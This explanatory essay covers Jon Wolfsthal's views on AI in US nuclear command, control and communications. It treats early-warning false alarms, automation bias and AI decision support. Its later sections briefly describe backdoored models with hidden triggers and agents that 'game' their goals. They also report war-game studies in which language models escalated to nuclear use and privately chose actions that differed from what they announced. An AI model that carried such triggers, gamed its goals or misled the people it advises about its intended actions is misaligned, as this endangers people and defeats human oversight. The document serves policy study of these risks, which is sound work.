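# Jon Wolfsthal on AI in nuclear early warning, decision support and command-system modernization

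## What is nuclear command and control, and how does Wolfsthal approach AI in it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. The United States is modernizing its NC3, parts of which date from the Cold War, while the Pentagon pushes to adopt AI across the armed forces. Almost nobody debating AI in NC3 wants a machine to order a launch. People disagree much more about using AI for the work that precedes an order: detecting missiles, judging what an adversary is doing, and advising a president who may have only minutes to respond. Jon Wolfsthal, an American arms control expert, thinks this disagreement becomes easier to handle when people discuss particular uses rather than AI in general.

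Wolfsthal came to the subject from government. Under President Obama he was senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Before that he advised Vice President Biden on nuclear security and helped negotiate New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026. In 1995–96 he was the on-site monitor at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, according to *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). He directed the Global Risk program at FAS, a Washington think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, from October 2023 until early 2026. The Point (2026), an Australian outlet, called him the "outgoing" director on February 20, and in March FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear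 Risks* (2026) thanked him as the former director. Neither mentions a new post.

His papers on AI in NC3 come from a single event. On February 27, 2025, FAS gathered 30 people from government, Congress, universities and think tanks in Washington for an unclassified workshop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was FAS's partner and paid for it. The proceedings came out that June as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), and they have several authors:

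- Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, who worked on AI policy at FAS, wrote an introduction to NC3 and AI.
- Wolfsthal alone wrote "Emerging Areas of AI-Nuclear Consensus".
- Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, wrote about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.
- The summary of the discussion and the recommendations carry no byline. They belong to FAS, or to participants whom FAS does not name.

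Wolfsthal is less closely connected to later publications from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a long study of NC3 modernization, gives only the views of its author, Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser. The March 2026 report covers a second roundtable, held on February 10, 2026. Yong-Bee Lim led that project by the time the report appeared, and the outside analysts Ankit Panda and Austin Long wrote the background papers. A participant in a part-time fellowship on AI safety policy wrote the memo that became FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

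### Always and never

The United States has more than 3,700 nuclear weapons. Wolfsthal and Stephenson describe the purpose of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system as an "Always/Never" mission: the weapons must work whenever the president or a lawful successor properly orders their use, and it must be impossible for anyone to use them otherwise. Hays uses the technical terms positive control and negative control for these two requirements. Any proposal to add AI has to meet both, and they are in tension. Transmitting an order faster helps with "always", but doing so by removing a check makes "never" harder to guarantee.

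Wolfsthal and Stephenson divide the work of NC3 into five functions, taken from a 2019 report by the analyst Jeffrey Larsen. The last column below lists uses of AI that participants in the 2026 roundtable discussed.

| Function | Example | Where AI could come in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation monitoring | Warning leaders of a missile launch and assessing the attack | Combining data from many sensors |
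| Planning | Preparing strike options in advance, or adapting them in a crisis | Drafting and checking plans |
| Decision-making | The president conferring with commanders in real time | Advice to the president |
| Force management | Maintaining weapons, training crews, dispersing forces | Training and logistics |
| Force direction | Transmitting a strike order, or an order to stop | More resilient communications; at the extreme, automated launch |

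The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Hays cites, has a similar list, also of five functions, from detection and warning to the management of forces. The 2026 roundtable added research and development, communications, and maintenance, making eight categories.

These functions rely on more than 250 separate programs, sensors and pieces of equipment, by Wolfsthal and Stephenson's count. (The workshop summary gives "over 200 programs of record", so the figure depends on what one counts.) Engineers added them over decades, and they differ enormously in how much harm a mistake could do. A fault in a missile-warning display is far more dangerous than one in a spare-parts database, though both systems are part of NC3. The question "should AI be in NC3?" is therefore too broad to have a useful answer, and Wolfsthal's method starts from that premise.

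### Which kinds of AI are already in use

Software in NC3 can be rule-based, predictive or generative. In rule-based software, people write the instructions as if/then statements, such as "if a sensor registers a heat source with certain properties, flag a possible launch." The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Predictive AI learns patterns from data and uses them to classify, spot anomalies or forecast. Wolfsthal and Stephenson suggest using it to find military hardware in satellite images. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, images and other media. In NC3 it might write training scenarios or, much more contentiously, recommend military action.

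The FAS papers disagree on whether rule-based programs count as AI. Wolfsthal and Stephenson say that in discussions of NC3, the term AI generally means systems that learn from data, as opposed to rule-based programs. The unsigned workshop summary includes rule-based programs as "classic AI". The definition affects how far adoption appears to have gone. Under the broader one, AI is an established part of early warning. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, report that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate.

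There is less public evidence of AI in NC3 under the narrower definition. Wolfsthal and Stephenson write that the US military has for years used "narrow AI tools", built for one task, to process signals intelligence and early-warning data. Mishra and Reiner describe a system called Pathfinder at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously the data sat in separate systems, and no operator could see all of it. Wolfsthal and Stephenson say it is unclear from public reporting whether NC3 contains any generative AI, and according to the workshop summary, it was unclear whether the government was even considering it. Most of the relevant detail is classified, so these statements describe what outsiders knew in 2025.

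The kind of AI matters because systems that learn can behave in ways their designers did not plan. Wolfsthal and Stephenson list the familiar weaknesses of these systems, starting with their need for a great deal of data. An attacker can fool them with changes too small for a person to notice, or can corrupt the data they learn from. Even experts often cannot explain a given output, performance drops when real conditions differ from those in training, and language models sometimes invent things. Wolfsthal and Stephenson also expected predictive and generative AI to merge into agents that plan and act over many steps. In early 2025 Wolfsthal could still call such agents "rudimentary", but that is no longer true. The merger makes it harder to approve one kind of AI for NC3 while keeping another out.

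### Sorting uses by risk

Wolfsthal begins his solo paper by saying that experts in his field tend to see nuclear weapons through a "theological" lens, and that their opinions on AI in NC3 divide along the same lines. Some strongly support the technology as part of deterrence. Others are extremely skeptical of it, much as they doubt that humans can reliably control nuclear weapons at all. But he finds that when the same people discuss specific applications, their debates become "less theological and more constructive". He bases this on long experience of such meetings and offers no survey to back it. The 2025 workshop lends it some support, since a mixed group agreed fairly easily about several uses.

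Wolfsthal proposes asking whether each use of AI carries high risk, low risk, no risk, or a risk that is unknown and possibly unknowable. He would keep unknowable risks out of nuclear operations, along with unacceptable ones. In their joint paper, he and Stephenson similarly say that an inability to define risk and benefit should itself count in the decision.

Instead of trying to grade every component of NC3, Wolfsthal starts with the uses of AI that most or all informed observers would reject, which he thinks may be more productive. His clearest case is giving AI the authority to launch. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and he sees signs that Russian officials think similarly, although Russia has not joined the diplomatic initiatives. Wolfsthal concedes that nobody has settled what "effective control" means.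 He uses this case to show that agreement is possible, and then asks which other uses deserve the same suspicion.

Predictive maintenance is at the safe end of the range of uses. An AI system estimates from records of past failures when a part will fail next, so that a crew can replace it in time. Wolfsthal says that an analyst who dislikes automation in nuclear operations on principle may have little or no concern about this. He doesn't give a test for assigning a use to a category, but the workshop participants came close to one. They concluded that AI helps most where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the output. Maintenance fits all of these conditions well. Parts fail often enough to leave a record, a technician can inspect the part, and a wrong prediction usually wastes some money or some hours of work.

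Using AI to infer an adversary's intent fails the same test. Wolfsthal describes it as one of the "small and subtle" applications, and it is dangerous partly because it can look like a minor improvement to an intelligence display. In his example, the same satellite image could produce either a green box with the words "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red box with "missile launch preparation detected". The green box reports what a sensor detected, but the red box adds a claim about what the other side means to do, even though the fueling might be part of an exercise. A leader who sees the red box begins with a different view of the situation, and may not realize that software made the inference. Aguirre points out that real nuclear crises are too rare to supply the data needed to train such software, and warns about training language models on crisis scenarios they generated themselves.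 Nobody can check whether the inference is right in the minutes a leader has to decide.

Wolfsthal's method is hardest to apply to the uses in between, such as early warning. The workshop summary lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, explaining that "classic AI" merges the data streams there. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment, however, says AI in early warning brings significantly higher stakes than AI in, for instance, modeling aging warheads. Both can be right if they refer to different software, and the workshop participants did see more risk in a function once someone proposed generative AI for it. A function therefore has no fixed place in Wolfsthal's scheme. Its place depends on what the software does, what kind it is, and how long a person has to check it.

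Whether an AI use seems destabilizing also depends on which country has it. Wolfsthal imagines China combining large numbers of underwater drones with AI models of the ocean to find American missile submarines. The United States relies on these submarines more than any other weapon to survive a first strike, and strategists would readily call the Chinese program destabilizing. Yet Wolfsthal finds it hard to imagine a president telling the US Navy to stop looking for Russian and Chinese missile submarines. Even if American experts agree about a use, Russia or China may see it differently.

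### Three pressures toward adoption

Wolfsthal and Stephenson expect the pressure to add AI to grow whatever the experts conclude, and they name three sources. One is enthusiasm, which they call the "shiny new object" dynamic. AI is powerful in some roles, officials are always looking for ways to improve NC3, and a few analysts want to take its use very far. As an example, they cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's 2024 article in *War on the Rocks*, "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever". A "dead hand" is a system for automatic retaliation.

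AI may also drift into core NC3 systems without anyone deciding to put it there, as ordinary computing comes to depend on it for basic functions. This pressure is perhaps the most awkward for Wolfsthal's method, because people can only sort the uses that someone brings to them. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2026 that some proposals already called for building commercial systems into future NC3.

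The third pressure comes from commanders who see advantages in AI. Wolfsthal and Stephenson say that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, saw potential value in AI for secure communications. They cite Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), but Cotton makes a much broader case there, closer to the uses that worry Wolfsthal. The article reports his October 28, 2024 speech, the *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, in which Cotton (2024) said that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled, "human-led" decision support tools for complex and time-sensitive situations. He expected AI to help people make better decisions, but said the military must never let it decide in their place.

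Cotton's argument was mostly about data. STRATCOM had more than its staff could use, in incompatible formats, and people still entered some of it by hand. According to *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025), he said the following month that terabytes of data would "hit the floor" without AI. If a president asked for a plan, Cotton wanted to come back with options in a couple of minutes, not a couple of hours. He spoke of handling surveillance reports faster and knowing the status of his own forces, and denied wanting anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war.

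By March 2025 this had become formal policy. In a written statement to Congress that Mishra and Reiner quote, Cotton said STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly. Cotton's statement also promised to keep a human "in the loop" when the forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use and in every critical step of "informing" that decision. Because it includes "informing", the promise goes further than a ban on automated launch and, read literally, covers the display with the red box.

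Other officers proposed narrower uses. At a symposium that Trevithick attended in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested using AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. This use is much closer to the secure communications that Wolfsthal and Stephenson mention. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force talked about predictive maintenance. Admiral Richard Correll has since succeeded Cotton as head of STRATCOM, and his emphasis on technology continues the same push, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025).

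Cotton acknowledged the risks in the October speech, asking for research into cascading effects, unexpected behavior and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". The last of these is close to the drift that Wolfsthal and Stephenson describe. Workshop participants with government experience said that adoption is also slowed because much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI and people who work on NC3 avoid taking chances with it. Other participants doubted that leaders would be as cautious, because in their experience leaders often accept AI more readily than the people who work under them.

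## Could AI in early warning make a false alarm more likely?

AI could make a nuclear false alarm less or more likely, depending on where in the warning process engineers put it. A warning goes through several stages before anyone tells the president that an attack is under way. STRATCOM described these stages in a 2011 instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes 2026) summarizes the redacted text. (Peter Hayes, who directs the institute, is not the Peter Hays whose study FAS published.) Newer procedures may have replaced parts of the instruction, but Hayes thinks its basic design still holds.

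### From sensor to warning

The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the equipment involved and where AI might fit, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds some current projects. Combining their accounts, the process runs roughly as follows:

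1. Satellites register the heat of a rocket engine. Ground radars pick up the missile later, once it has climbed above the horizon. AI could monitor the sensors' own readings for signs of a faulty instrument.
2. Software and operators separate a possible launch from the background, which includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reject false missile tracks at this stage, using an object's speed, shape and altitude.
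3. They work out from the launch's location and direction whether it threatens anyone. AI could compare its heat signature with those of earlier launches.
4. Computers match satellite reports with radar tracks to produce a single picture. AI could do this faster and with more kinds of data. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, has announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss.
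5. An alert goes to command centers, where officers check it against other sources and confer. The commander of NORAD assesses whether North America is under attack. AI could add intelligence about the adversary, or write the summary that the officers read.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how quickly AI will spread through these stages. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way and the safeguards as missing. The two assessments are compatible, since integration can proceed even as a low priority.

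At each stage, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. A more sensitive setting catches more real launches but also mistakes sunlight for a launch more often. In its instruction, as quoted by Hayes, STRATCOM treats this balance as adjustable and concedes that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. For an attack on the United States, STRATCOM allows "little room for error". An AI system has to strike the same balance, so a claim that it reduces false alarms means little without a figure for the real launches it would miss.

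### Why two sensors are better than one

The main protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the US practice of confirming an attack with two different kinds of sensor, normally satellite infrared and ground radar. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. Hayes's summary describes a slightly looser rule, in which a satellite detection starts the reporting and dual phenomenology helps determine how serious the threat is.

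The two sensors depend on different physical effects, so the same accident is unlikely to fool both. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and produced a false warning. The moon doesn't look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like one, but it doesn't produce a missile track on radar.

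Wolfsthal told *Wired* in August 2025 that, at this stage, AI should not count as one of the two confirmations under this rule. "At this stage" leaves him room to change his mind, but this is still his clearest position on early warning. His workshop papers are less definite on the subject and do not discuss dual phenomenology.

However accurate AI is, a model that analyzes satellite data adds no new observation, which is a good reason for his position. If the satellite data indicate a launch and the model's output matches, officers still have only one observation, and counting the model as a second would count the same evidence twice.

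The rule helps less if both sensors feed the same AI system, because one software mistake could produce both the satellite confirmation and the radar confirmation that the rule requires. The numbers below are based on an illustrative error rate, in which each sensor channel wrongly indicates an attack in one of every 1,000 ambiguous cases. Real error rates may be very different.

| Arrangement | Chance that both channels are wrong in a given case |
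| --- | --- |
| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same channels, plus a shared AI layer that fools both once in 10,000 cases | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The same shared layer, but AI also makes each channel ten times more accurate | Still about 1 in 10,000 |
| A separate AI system in each channel, each making its channel ten times more accurate, with no shared failure | 1 in 100,000,000 |

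If the two channels are independent, the chance that both err at once is 1/1,000 times 1/1,000, or one in a million. A shared layer adds a 1/10,000 chance of a joint error. That makes a joint error about 100 times more likely, even though the shared failure is ten times rarer than an error in either channel alone. Better sensors don't help much, because the shared failure doesn't depend on them.

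The last row supports using AI in early warning, since AI makes the whole system safer if it improves each channel separately. But the channels have to fail independently, and two models trained on the same data or built by the same developer may share blind spots. Testing could not easily rule this out, because showing with 95 percent confidence that a shared failure is rarer than one in a million would take about three million realistic trials without one.

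### How officers caught earlier false alarms

Something like a shared layer has already failed twice, without any AI. Forden describes both cases in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. On November 9, 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet strike because someone had put a realistic training tape into the live warning computer. Missile crews received preliminary warnings, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In June 1980, a single failed chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200, and the numbers differed between command posts.

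In both cases the sensors were working, and the fault was in the computers between the sensors and the officers. The officers checked the raw data and found no missiles, and in 1979 they canceled the alert within minutes. The same check would work for a faulty AI layer only if officers could bypass the AI just as fast and had a reason to try. The 1980 display was suspicious because its numbers made no sense, but an AI system's mistake might look as coherent as the training tape.

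Satellites probably helped as a second kind of sensor in 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. President Yeltsin activated the device that connects the Russian president with military advisers in a nuclear crisis. Forden infers that the device must have shown no wider attack, because Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields.

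AI might have caught some of these errors. Agahi suggests using it to recognize when a faulty sensor has caused a warning, and such software could plausibly have flagged the erratic numbers of 1980. The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 would have been harder to catch. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible toward the satellite. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before. A model trained on the system's earlier data might have had no example of such an alignment.

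### Would an officer overrule the machine?

The duty officer that night was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. When the new satellite system reported several launches from the United States, he decided not to pass the warning to his superiors. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Petrov had repeatedly been told to expect a massive strike, so the small number made him doubt the alarm.

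In his paper for the 2025 workshop, Aguirre uses Petrov to introduce automation bias. Petrov did not defer to the machine, but Aguirre's point is that few people would have done the same. He calls it "a hard and a rare thing" to decide that the machines are wrong. According to the journalist Don Sweeney, Petrov told BBC News thirty years after the false alarm that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, though this was his opinion and can't be tested now.

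Aguirre argues that a nuclear crisis would make the bias worse. Research in other fields has found that people rely on technology more when the stakes are high and time is short. Missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to verify an AI system's conclusions independently, and officers already distrust the country that the system identifies as the attacker. Keeping a human "in the loop" may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Aguirre concedes that trust in machines is often justified, and that some people make the opposite mistake and ignore useful analysis.

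He cites no particular experiment, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a relevant one in 2024, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with decision aids that included an AI system. The participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to trusting it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the AI as highly competent also mattered.

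The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results do not show how often a trained warning officer would defer to AI. They are evidence against the idea that everyone trusts AI. They also suggest that a short introduction to AI could be worse than none, which matters for presidents and senior advisers, who may know only a little about the system.

Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Until it does, the strike is weak evidence about automation bias in particular.

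Better software could strengthen the bias. Operators get little practice doubting a system that has been right for years, and some workshop participants worried that people would lose skills and panic if the AI failed. The danger depends on both the number of false alarms and how likely people are to believe each one. If AI cut the number of false alarms to a tenth, but officers became twenty times more likely to believe each remaining one, the risk of acting on a false alarm would double.

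### When somebody wants the system to fail

An adversary could also cause errors deliberately. Wolfsthal and Stephenson warn of corrupted training data, deceptive inputs and hidden triggers, which an attacker plants in a model so that it behaves well in testing but harmfully once it receives a particular signal. In the *Wired* interview, which PC Gamer quotes, Wolfsthal feared that automating parts of the system would "create vulnerabilities that an adversary can exploit", or produce recommendations that people "aren't equipped to understand".

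Deliberate interference changes the calculation in the table because an attacker can time it for a crisis, while an accident that happens once in 10,000 cases will probably not happen during one. A shared AI layer is also an attractive target, because an attacker who can fool it doesn't need to fool the satellites and the radars separately.

A nuclear-armed state has a less obvious motive for faking an attack by its own forces, since it would risk a real attack in return. It would gain more from hiding a launch or making American officers distrust their warnings. A third party hoping to start a war between two other states would have a clearer motive for causing a false alarm. Manipulation therefore threatens both halves of the always/never requirement, and perhaps "always" more than "never".

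Wolfsthal and Stephenson drew up their list in early 2025. AI models have become far more capable since, which has made some entries more pressing. They described agents that "game" their goals, technically following instructions while defeating their purpose, as an emerging issue. Agents now carry out long tasks on their own, which gives them more opportunities to do this. Models are also still unevenly reliable. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable of February 2026 called them "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

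Other weaknesses on the list have little to do with how capable a model is. Early-warning software can learn from many test launches, but nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. A real attack would differ from the training data, and an unusual reflection of sunlight might too. Progress in general-purpose models also may not carry over to a specialized missile classifier.

### The case that the added risk is small

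Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, is less worried. In his background paper for the 2026 roundtable, he accepts that AI could cause a false alarm, but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated assessment. Computers already process the infrared and radar data with little human help. AI is good at combining different inputs quickly when there is plenty of historical data, as there is from past missile launches.

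Long is right to compare AI with the existing warning system, which has mistaken a training tape for a Soviet attack. Opponents of AI cannot treat that system's error rate as zero. But Long offers no figures and doesn't discuss what happens if one AI system handles both confirmations. Some participants at the same roundtable thought that using AI to integrate data from early-warning sites could increase the risk of accidental error.

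One of Long's examples is also riskier than he suggests. He would let AI quickly add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness or patrol patterns to the assessment of a possible attack. This makes statistical sense, because an attack is more likely when the other side's forces are on alert. But the same ambiguous flash would then look more like an attack during a crisis, when leaders are already inclined to believe the worst. It would also add a judgment about intent to a question about missiles, which is the step that worries Wolfsthal in his example of the red and green boxes. Context can also help, as it did when Petrov doubted the satellites because he knew how a nuclear war would probably begin.

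Long's view is close to that of the 2025 workshop, whose participants were thinking of rule-based software when they rated early warning as low-stakes. Wolfsthal objects to a different role, in which AI supplies part of the proof that an attack is real. An officer who doubts a filter's output can check the underlying radar track, but if AI has replaced radar as the second confirmation, there may be no track to check.

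Neither position settles what to do about a learning system that merges satellite and radar data but does not formally count as a confirmation. Such a system would comply with Wolfsthal's rule as he stated it, but could still make both channels misleading at once. To keep the protection the rule is meant to give, the military would have to let officers see each sensor's data before the AI combined it, as they could in 1979.

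## Would AI advice give leaders more time to decide, or less?

Hays tests the American system against an imagined crisis with Russia over the Baltic. Diplomacy has collapsed, Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles, hackers are inside NATO's networks, and US satellites detect heat that might precede a launch. If Russia then fires, the United States has 15 to 30 minutes before intercontinental missiles land. Hypersonic weapons, or missiles launched from submarines or from within the region, may leave only a few minutes.

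Officials spend that time in a series of secure calls known as threat conferences. In the early ones, they assess the warning. In a missile attack conference, they then confirm the details and go through the response options with the president, who chooses one and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. They oversee the transmission of the order in a final conference. The president's decision time is what remains after all the other steps.

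Suppose officers need eight minutes to detect and confirm an attack, four to reach and brief the president, and six to send an order and launch. These figures are invented, but they show where AI could make a difference.

| Warning before impact | Decision time without AI | Decision time if AI halves the confirming and briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 15 minutes | None (3 minutes too late) | 3 minutes |

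With 30 minutes' warning, AI gives the president 50% more time to decide. With 15 minutes' warning, a president without AI would have to wait, because he could not launch before the missiles landed. AI gives him three minutes to decide whether to launch, so he could start a nuclear war based on an analysis that nobody has time to check.

The deadline also depends partly on policy. Hays writes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, launch after the first detonations, or "ride out" the attack and respond later. A president willing to ride out the attack isn't bound by the missiles' flight time, provided enough weapons survive, above all on submarines. So decision time depends on how well a country can hide its weapons as well as on how fast it can analyze a warning.

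### Where the saved minutes go

Hays makes the optimistic case that if AI makes warning data clearer, more people can take part in the conferences and talk for longer. But officials may not use the saved minutes this way. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, speeding up the whole conflict. Once staff can produce options in two minutes, a president who takes ten minutes to decide may look indecisive. A rival that knows the staff work faster may also plan for a faster American response and speed up its own.

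Hays warns that speeding up the process can bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. He compares the danger to what happened in 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. He also points out that the electronic locks on nuclear weapons are designed to slow the process down.

A panelist at the February 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable went further and argued that delay can calm a crisis. Diplomacy and other human channels let governments move more slowly and with more restraint. The argument is more convincing for the days before a launch than for the minutes after one. In Hays's scenario, a slow exchange with Moscow might stop the crisis before anyone fires, but once missiles are in the air, delay mainly helps if the warning is false or the president is willing to ride out the attack. Software that speeds up confirmation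 of a launch is therefore easier to defend than software that speeds up everything from the first troop movement onward.

### Wolfsthal's three objections

Wolfsthal's objections to AI advice are about its quality and its source, so they would hold even if it did save time.

In his August 2025 interview with *Wired*, Wolfsthal discussed the idea of modeling Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping from the leader's own words. Such a model might reproduce those words very accurately, but using it to predict the leader's actions assumes that he meant what he said, which nobody can test. For example, a model that takes Putin's nuclear threats literally will predict nuclear use too often, and a model that discounts them needs other evidence of how much to discount. Human analysts have the same difficulty, and engineers could add a record of the leader's actions to the data. But a percentage on a screen can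 make a guess look like a measurement, whereas an analyst can say that they don't know whether the leader is bluffing.

Wolfsthal's second objection is that the way options are presented influences people's judgment, as in his example of the green and red boxes. He offers it as an illustration and cites no experiment. The workshop participants agreed that more psychological research was needed on how people react to framings and patterns of options.

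His third objection is about accountability. Congress confirms or promotes many of the civilian and military leaders who advise a president, which Wolfsthal considers part of the system of checks and balances. He says these people have "certain intangible democratic advantages" over an AI system. This is perhaps the weakest of his three objections, because the national security adviser needs no Senate confirmation and the president alone decides, whoever gives the advice. Still, Congress can question a general about bad advice, and a general can refuse to tell a president what he or she wants to hear.

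### From the Black Book to an interactive adviser

Austin Long's background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable is a good test of these objections. Presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material called the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book". Long imagines changing it in small steps and asks at each one whether the change would alter a decision. The last column below applies Wolfsthal's objections to Long's steps, a comparison neither man makes himself.

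| Decision aid | What changes | Objections that apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper binder | Nothing | Presentation, though staff can review every page in advance |
| The same material on a tablet | Layout | Presentation |
| Three-dimensional displays | Emphasis | Presentation, more strongly |
| Links to other databases | The president can search without a staff officer | Presentation and some loss of accountability |
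| Software that infers what the president wants to know | Software selects the information | Presentation and accountability; also foreign leaders' intentions, if it selects predictions about them |
| Software that recommends actions, with pros and cons | Software compares the options | All three |

Wolfsthal's point about presentation applies even to the binder, so it can't be a reason to reject AI in particular. The important change comes when the software begins to infer what the president is looking for, because he then doesn't know what it left out. Until then, he can see what he asked for, and people can check the content beforehand.

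The objection about foreign leaders applies fully once the software recommends actions. Any list of the disadvantages of a limited strike on Russia depends on a prediction of how Putin would respond, so the software has to model him even if its advice never mentions him.

Long's last step partly answers the accountability objection, because his adviser would rank options by a "pre-determined and defined set of objective parameters". Officials could argue about those parameters in peacetime, and Congress could examine them. But somebody still has to make the political judgment of how much risk to an American city is worth accepting to destroy a Russian missile. A language model's recommendations also don't come from a short list of weights that a committee can read. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before, and he urges considerable caution.

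### What a good adviser might add

The argument for going further is that leaders in a crisis overlook things. Hays suggests that AI could model escalation paths, simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that aren't obvious. He wants it to show trade-offs instead of a yes-or-no choice, so that civilian leaders have room to consider diplomacy. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought AI might also offset human bias with a more balanced analysis.

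Some in the military want AI advice. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has heard senior commanders ask for someone who can "take all the results from a war game" and use them in a crisis, according to Futurism. She worries that a flawed system might present nuclear conflict to officials as unavoidable.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to make human bias worse. They argue that current systems could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Long sees a related problem in planning, where AI could generate new strike options faster than decision-makers can absorb them. Extra options help a president who has a day to think, but with only three minutes he may be better off with two that he understands.

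### What language models do in war games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of the early studies of how language models behave in simulated crises, both co-authored by Schneider. In the first, which used games between invented countries, most models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The second compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Hirsh (2025) writes in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that Schneider saw a "disturbing pattern" in such games.

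In a longer experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

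Claude crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model selected any of the eight options for concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 seemed cautious in games without a deadline, where it crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it became aggressive, crossing the threshold every time and winning 75 percent of the games. This matters because a president would most want a model's help when time is short.

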